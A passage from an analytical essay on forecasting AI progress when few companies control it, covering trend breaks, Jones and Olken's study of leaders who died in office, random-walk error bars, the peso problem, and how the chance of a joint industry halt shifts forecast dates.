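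The method also detects only sudden gains. It misses a trend that stalls, as the growth of the largest training runs did after 2018, and it doesn't count a jump if the trend later catches up all at once. The argument about AI covers both sudden gains and stalls, and the possibility of a stall probably worries more forecasters. Grace did find that the growth rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is more often the start of a faster trend, as it was for sequencing in 2008, than a one-off.

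### National leaders who died in office

A study of national economies comes closer to an experiment. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, asked whether growth changes when a country's leader does. Most changes of leader can't be used to test this, because a recession may lead to an election defeat or a coup. So they studied leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Excluding the 28 who were assassinated and those without enough growth data left 57 deaths.

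For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year itself. The two averages would differ by chance even if leaders made no difference. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages over *T* years has a variance of 2σ²/*T*. Jones and Olken divided each squared change in growth by this amount and averaged the results:

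*J* = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/*T*)

*J* should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It was 1.31, which chance alone would rarely produce. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, *J* also gives the size of a leader's effect:

θ = σ√((*J* − 1)/*T*)

With σ at 6% and *T* at five years, θ is about 1.5 percentage points, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about that much to growth every year. When Jones and Olken moved the deaths five or six years earlier in the data, the effect disappeared, as it should.

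The comparison of political systems is the part relevant to concentrated decisions. Among autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect was about 2.1 points. Among democratic leaders, the estimates showed no effect on growth. Within the autocracies, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were some. It was also much stronger without a legislature than with one. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, then grew by 2.4% a year under his successors.

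This is the best evidence for premise 3 outside AI, because nobody chose the cases for their outcomes and the deaths came at random times. But finding an effect in one group and none in another does not quite show that the groups differ, particularly with so few deaths in each. The poorest countries showed no effect on average, perhaps because leaders of weak states cannot do much good or harm. The effect is also modest compared with ordinary noise. With σ at 6%, growth typically changes by 3.8 points between one five-year period and the next, even if leaders have no effect. A leader's death raises that to about 4.3 points.

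A forecaster also could not have predicted whether growth would rise or fall. Average growth across all 57 deaths changed by a tenth of a point, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution and found that few could be confidently distinguished from zero. A concentrated decision may therefore widen the range of outcomes without giving anyone a reason to change the central forecast.

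It isn't obvious which kind of leader the head of an AI laboratory resembles. Amodei could postpone a training run, which suggests a good deal of personal power. But a chief executive also answers to a board, lenders, and a few very large suppliers and customers, and in Jones and Olken's results, constraints of that sort made the effect fade. Their study also measures what happens when one person replaces another, not how often the same person changes course.

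### How far selected cases can settle the matter

Moore's law is famous for being smooth and the sequencing curve for being rough, so selecting famous cases means selecting partly by outcome, which AI Impacts did deliberately. Such cases can still refute a universal claim. One long, steady curve from a small industry can show that having few decision-makers doesn't always produce a rough curve, and the memory market of the 1990s shows that having many doesn't always produce a smooth one. But these cases can't show how much rougher concentrated industries are on average, which a forecaster would need to know to adjust a forecast.

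The number of decision-makers also depends on which layer of an industry one counts, so someone who has already seen the curve can usually find a layer that explains it. Sequencing has few decision-makers if one counts the suppliers of machines and many if one counts the laboratories that use them. Solar power has millions of buyers, a few large subsidy schemes and, in 2006, seven makers of silicon.

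In a fair test, researchers would draw industries from a list compiled for another purpose, count the decision-makers before looking at the curves, and decide in advance what counts as a break. They would also need a large sample. If 20% of dispersed industries and 40% of concentrated ones had a break in a given decade, researchers would need about 80 industries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that doubling at the usual 5% significance level. AI Impacts had 38 trends in all after several years of work.

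## Forecasting a series that few people control

No one seems to have run such a test, but forecasters have to publish figures anyway. Under Premise 5, they should treat series that few people control partly as they treat particular events. That could mean drawing wider error bars around the trend or making another kind of forecast. Wider bars are enough if surprise decisions are frequent and mostly independent, but they are the wrong way to account for a rare decision that stops every developer at once.

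### How errors grow along a trend

A forecaster who fits a straight line to past data assumes that departures from the line are temporary, so after a bad year the series should return to it. A *random walk with drift* drops that assumption. Each year's value equals the previous year's value, plus an average change, plus a surprise:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the quantity of interest, or its logarithm if the quantity grows exponentially. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the shocks, *n*, have a standard deviation of *K*. Each year's growth starts from where the last year ended, so a shock shifts every later value. The stock of AI chips probably behaves like this, since a company that cancels a data centre rarely builds an extra one the next year to make up for it.

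To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the average of the last *m* yearly changes. The expected squared error is

*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ in the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and over τ years an error in the yearly rate is multiplied by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². With ten years of data, new shocks cause most of the error in a two-year forecast, and the uncertain drift causes most of it in a twenty-year forecast.

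Concentration enters the formula through *K*, which is σ√*H* for a total with independent actors, so fewer actors mean a larger error at every horizon. But if the same few companies also produced the past data, the measured *K* already includes their shocks. A forecaster who widened the error bars again because there are only five companies would count concentration twice. An adjustment makes sense only if concentration has increased since the data began. For example, if the effective number of actors fell from twelve to eight, *K* should rise by about 22%.

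### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the formula on historical data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible past date, they estimated the drift and *K* from the six years before it and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

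The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fitted well when 63% of each year's shock was assumed to repeat in the following year. A delayed factory could cause this repetition by lowering output in two calendar years, but averaging prices over a year can also produce it. For solar modules, the model used 33 years of data and gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

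Some of the 53 records, including the one for genome sequencing, contain breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks separately, but the breaks contributed to the forecast errors they measured. They concluded that trends remain predictable despite the breaks. This is good evidence that an extrapolation with realistic error bars can work even when the forecaster doesn't know who makes the decisions.

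The test somewhat overstates how well extrapolation would do in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond excluded the 13 technologies on the basis of their full records, which nobody had at the time. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose by an average of about 14% a year. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining technologies were chemicals and metals.

The test also covers costs, whereas many AI forecasts concern quantities. Farmer and Lafond warn that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. An example is their own rough extrapolation that solar energy would reach 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin.

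Their data give little support for a fixed penalty on concentrated industries. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and a straight line fitted to the 53 technologies predicts *K* quite well from the rate of improvement. The line predicts yearly shocks of about 0.40 on the logarithmic scale for transistor prices, but the actual figure was 0.24, perhaps because the chip industry planned its progress. For solar modules, which have millions of buyers, it predicts about 0.10, and the actual figure was 0.15. Two cases prove little, but both differ from the line in the opposite direction from the one premise 1 suggests.

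Fitting another curve to the same history does not help much either. Under *Wright's law*, costs fall by a fixed fraction each time cumulative production doubles, so the forecaster extrapolates from production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that this method and ordinary extrapolation over time usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Improving on the trend therefore requires new information, such as companies' plans.

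### Turning shocks into dates

Suppose a capability index rises by an average of 15 points a year, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 3 points. These inputs are assumptions, chosen to be roughly like those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is expected to take 30/15 = 2 years, or 24 months, to rise 30 points. After two years, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2 points, which equals about 3.4 months of growth at the average rate. The index therefore has an 80% chance of reaching a level 30 points above today's between about 20 and 28 months from now.

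That calculation assumes the drift is known. If the forecaster had to estimate it from five years of data, the standard deviation would be 4.0 months. If the drift were known but 63% of each shock carried over, as in Farmer and Lafond's data, the standard deviation would be 4.1 months.

Independent shocks matter less, relative to the wait, for more distant levels. For a level 150 points away, the standard deviation of the arrival time is 7.6 months, or 6% of a ten-year wait, compared with 14% of the two-year wait. The drift also becomes easier to estimate with more data, as its standard error falls from 1.5 points a year after four years to 0.75 after sixteen. An industry could therefore miss its targets in most years and still have a dependable average rate.

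The result depends heavily on the size of the shocks. In the example, a typical yearly shock equals about ten weeks of progress. Among the fast-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, it was closer to nine months. Shocks of that size would raise the standard deviation of the two-year forecast to about 13 months. The comparison is loose because their data are prices and the AI index is built from test scores, but anyone who assumes 3 points is assuming that AI's short record is typical of its future.

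### The peso problem

For more than twenty years before 1976, the Mexican government held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar. Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones, which compensated depositors for the risk that the government would abandon the fixed rate. That risk did not show up in past exchange rates, so an economist who looked only at them would have thought that anyone could make a safe profit by buying pesos, collecting the interest and changing them back at the same rate. In 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

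Economists named the *peso problem* after this episode. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that markets can look flawed when prices allow for an outcome very different from present conditions. The possibility of such an outcome also makes the usual way of calculating error bars less reliable.

That method measures how far past values fell from the trend (the *residuals*) and assumes future values will scatter about as widely. If AI developers have never all halted together, every residual comes from a year without a joint halt. The residuals would look the same whether the chance of a halt next year was 1% or 20%. Collecting more of them would improve the estimate of *K* but not of that chance.

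A long enough record without a halt rules out a high yearly chance of one, but AI's record is short. The field has gone seven years without a halt, counting from 2019 and leaving out the partial pauses of 2026. If the yearly chance of a halt, *h*, were above about 35%, seven years without one would have been less than 5% likely, so the record excludes only values that high.

To choose a single figure, a forecaster needs a further assumption about *h*. *Laplace's rule of succession* treats all values of *h* as equally plausible before the first observation. After *n* years without a halt, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 2/(*n* + 3), which is 20% for seven years. Another standard starting assumption gives more weight to values of *h* near zero and near one, and lowers the chance to about 11%. Both calculations use the same seven years, so the results differ only because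 of the starting assumption.

Economists sometimes make up for a short record by pooling records from many countries. *Solving the Equity Risk Premium Puzzle* (2016) cites an estimate that economic disasters, with falls in output per head of 15% to 64%, have a probability of 1.5% to 2% a year. At 2%, a single country would have one every fifty years on average, so estimating the probability requires data from many countries. There is only one AI frontier, so it has no comparable set of records to pool. Farmer and Lafond pooled different technologies and found little evidence of unusually extreme forecast errors, but unlike frontier AI, a technology such as polyester faced no proposals to halt production worldwide.

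*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) complains that a researcher who ignores rare disasters "looks smart most of the time" and that other people are harmed when one happens. This is harsh on economists, but the incentive to ignore rare disasters is real. If a joint halt has a 20% chance, a forecaster who leaves it out will usually appear slightly more accurate than one who allows for it.

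### Adding a halt to the forecast

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of one 12-month halt by all developers before the index reaches its target. The forecast becomes a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 24 months with a weight of 80% and one centred on 36 months with a weight of 20%. The table shows the result for this and other probabilities. The index has a 50% chance of reaching its target by the median date and a 90% chance of reaching it by the 90th percentile.

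| Chance of a 12-month joint halt | Median (months) | 90th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| 5% | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| 10% | 24.5 | 31.7 |
| 20% | 25.1 | 36.0 |
| 30% | 25.9 | 37.5 |

With a 20% chance of a halt, the median moves by only about a month, but the 90th percentile moves by almost eight, to month 36. If there is no halt, the index almost certainly reaches the target before then, which accounts for 80 percentage points. The other ten come from the cases with a halt, half of which reach the target by month 36.

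Wider error bars would not reproduce this forecast, because they would overstate the chance of early arrival. The mixture has a mean of 26.4 months and a standard deviation of 5.9 months, and it gives a 3% chance of reaching the target within 18 months. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give 8%, even though the possibility of a halt is no reason to expect earlier arrival.

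In this example, joint halts barely affect the median forecast, but they matter to anyone who has to be ready for late arrival, such as an investor with loans to repay. The 90th percentile is most sensitive to the chance of a halt when that chance is between 5% and 20%, and seven years of data cannot narrow that range.

The example probably overstates the effect of a halt that applies only to training. If research continued and companies kept installing chips, developers would make up part of the lost time afterwards, so a 12-month halt would delay the target by less than 12 months.

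### Forecasting the companies one by one

A defender of forecasting could argue that concentration helps, because an analyst can read the accounts of five hyperscalers in a week but can't ask millions of households when they will buy solar panels. If knowing company plans reduced the typical surprise at each of five equal, independent firms from 30% to 10%, the volatility of their total would fall from 13.4% to 4.5%.

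Gabaix gives examples of economic totals that can't be explained without looking at single firms. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's economic growth in 2000. In December 2004, Microsoft's one-time dividend of $24 billion raised the growth of American personal income from 0.6% to 3.7%. Microsoft had announced the dividend that July, so an analyst could have predicted the jump months ahead from company news, but not from past income figures.

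He also reports that the granular residual, his measure of shocks to the 100 largest American firms, helps predict GDP growth even after accounting for existing predictors. This supports watching large firms, but the measure uses shocks that have already happened, and predicting the economic effects of a known shock, such as a strike, is easier than predicting the shock itself.

Spending is probably the easiest thing to follow at AI companies. Listed companies report their capital expenditure every quarter and usually give investors *guidance*, a public estimate of their spending for the year. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. Repeating the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have given a forecast 10% too low.

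Epoch AI's projection extended a trend rather than adding up the companies' own guidance, so it supports extrapolation at least as much as it supports tracking individual firms. But it was an easy test, because the quarter had already begun and the companies had presumably ordered most of the equipment. The same trend gives $770 billion for 2026, which would require spending to grow by about 14% a quarter for the rest of the year, compared with 11% in the first quarter. It gives over $1 trillion for 2027, and far more of that year's spending is still undecided.

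Construction times help show how much is still undecided. In its essay on longer development cycles, Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from the start of a project to its use, at different levels of investment.

| What the developer must do | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
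| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If a very large data centre takes at least two years to build, any that will open in the next two years is already under way, and an analyst can look for it. This limits how far capacity can exceed a forecast more than how far it can fall short, because a company can cancel a data centre much faster than it can build one. More than two years ahead, the companies themselves may not have decided what they will build.

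Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times lets a forecaster adjust the trend without guessing anyone's intentions. The rule is rough, and Epoch AI allows in the same essay that the true increase in lead times might be four months instead of eight. The rule also applies to a laboratory's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories gave them a larger share of it.

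### Secrecy, announcements and changed plans

A company's spending is much easier to see than how it uses the equipment it buys. Spending guidance covers chips for recommender systems and cloud customers as well as for frontier models. Costa's audit could not find the training compute of any closed model released in 2026, and a laboratory that withholds this figure for a finished run is unlikely to publish it for the next one.

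Companies also make announcements to influence others. A laboratory that announces a huge project may attract lenders, persuade suppliers to expand or discourage a competitor, even if it never builds all of it. In early 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, to the disbelief of investors and chip manufacturers. That is more than 400 times the value of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had by mid-2025, roughly $15 billion. An analyst who treated such plans as forecasts would have been far less accurate than one who extended OpenAI's past growth.

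AI companies change even plans they sincerely intend to follow. xAI first tried to work with Oracle's cloud business to train Grok 3, then decided that buying its own chips would be faster. It finished Colossus, the data centre where Grok 3 was trained, in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took one to two years. A forecaster tracking Oracle's building sites would have missed Colossus entirely, and a forecast based on typical construction times would have put its completion at least eight months too late. Anthropic postponed its next large training run only weeks before the planned start.

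People who study an industry closely can also make the same mistakes. Farmer and Lafond point out that experts share information, follow one another and may have an interest in the outcome. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond still recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts. For AI, it is sensible to rely on company information where companies have signed contracts or started construction, and on the trend for later years, with a separate allowance for decisions that could break the trend.

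### Combining the trend with particular decisions

The forecaster first extrapolates the trend, with error bars from the random-walk formula, and then lists the decisions and accidents that could break the series before the forecast date. The list should leave out ordinary delays and failed runs, because past residuals already include them. It should also cover events that would speed up progress, since listing only setbacks would bias the forecast towards late dates.

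Each event then needs a probability and a size. For a total, the size is the affected actors' share multiplied by how much they cut back. For a record, a pause by the leader alone delays the record by no more than the runner-up gap, provided that the runner-up keeps its pace. The table applies this to the record in the earlier example, again with assumed figures, including a runner-up gap of two months.

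| Event before the target | Assumed probability | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone pauses for six months | 30% | 2 months later |
| All developers halt for 12 months | 20% | 12 months later |
| A new training method lifts the record | 10% | 6 months earlier |

Three events that may or may not happen give eight possible combinations. If the events are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The chance that none of them happens is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Each combination shifts the bell curve of dates by the sum of its events' effects, and the forecast is the average of the eight curves, weighted by their probabilities. Its median is 25.3 months, with an 80% range from 19.5 to 36.2. The trend alone gave a median of 24 months and a range from 19.7 to 28.3.

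Removing the leader's pause, the most likely event in the table, would bring both the median and the 90th percentile forward by less than three weeks. Removing the joint halt would bring the 90th percentile back below 30 months. Estimating the chance of a joint halt is therefore a far better use of time than guessing what the leader will do alone. The order of importance would be different for a forecast of the leader's own next model, because no rival can make up for the leader's pause.

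A forecaster can make the chance of a joint halt less arbitrary by splitting it into steps. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a very serious AI accident within two years, and the chance of a joint halt is 40% if one happens and 5% if not. The total chance of a halt is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 19%. Every figure is still a judgement, but people can dispute each one separately, and it is clear which to change when there is news about an accident or a bill in Congress.

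The same accident might cause both the leader's pause and the joint halt, so treating them as independent is a simplification. The simplification matters little here, because adding two months to a 12-month delay barely changes the result. It would matter much more if the list contained several large events with a common cause, such as matching laws in the United States and China.

Publishing the trend forecast and the adjusted one side by side would let others check whether the adjustments help. The check needs many questions, because an event correctly given a 20% chance still fails to happen four times out of five. Over a hundred such questions, about twenty of the events should occur. Questions about individual companies, such as whether a data centre will open on time or a model will ship by the promised month, come up that often, but few questions about the whole frontier do.
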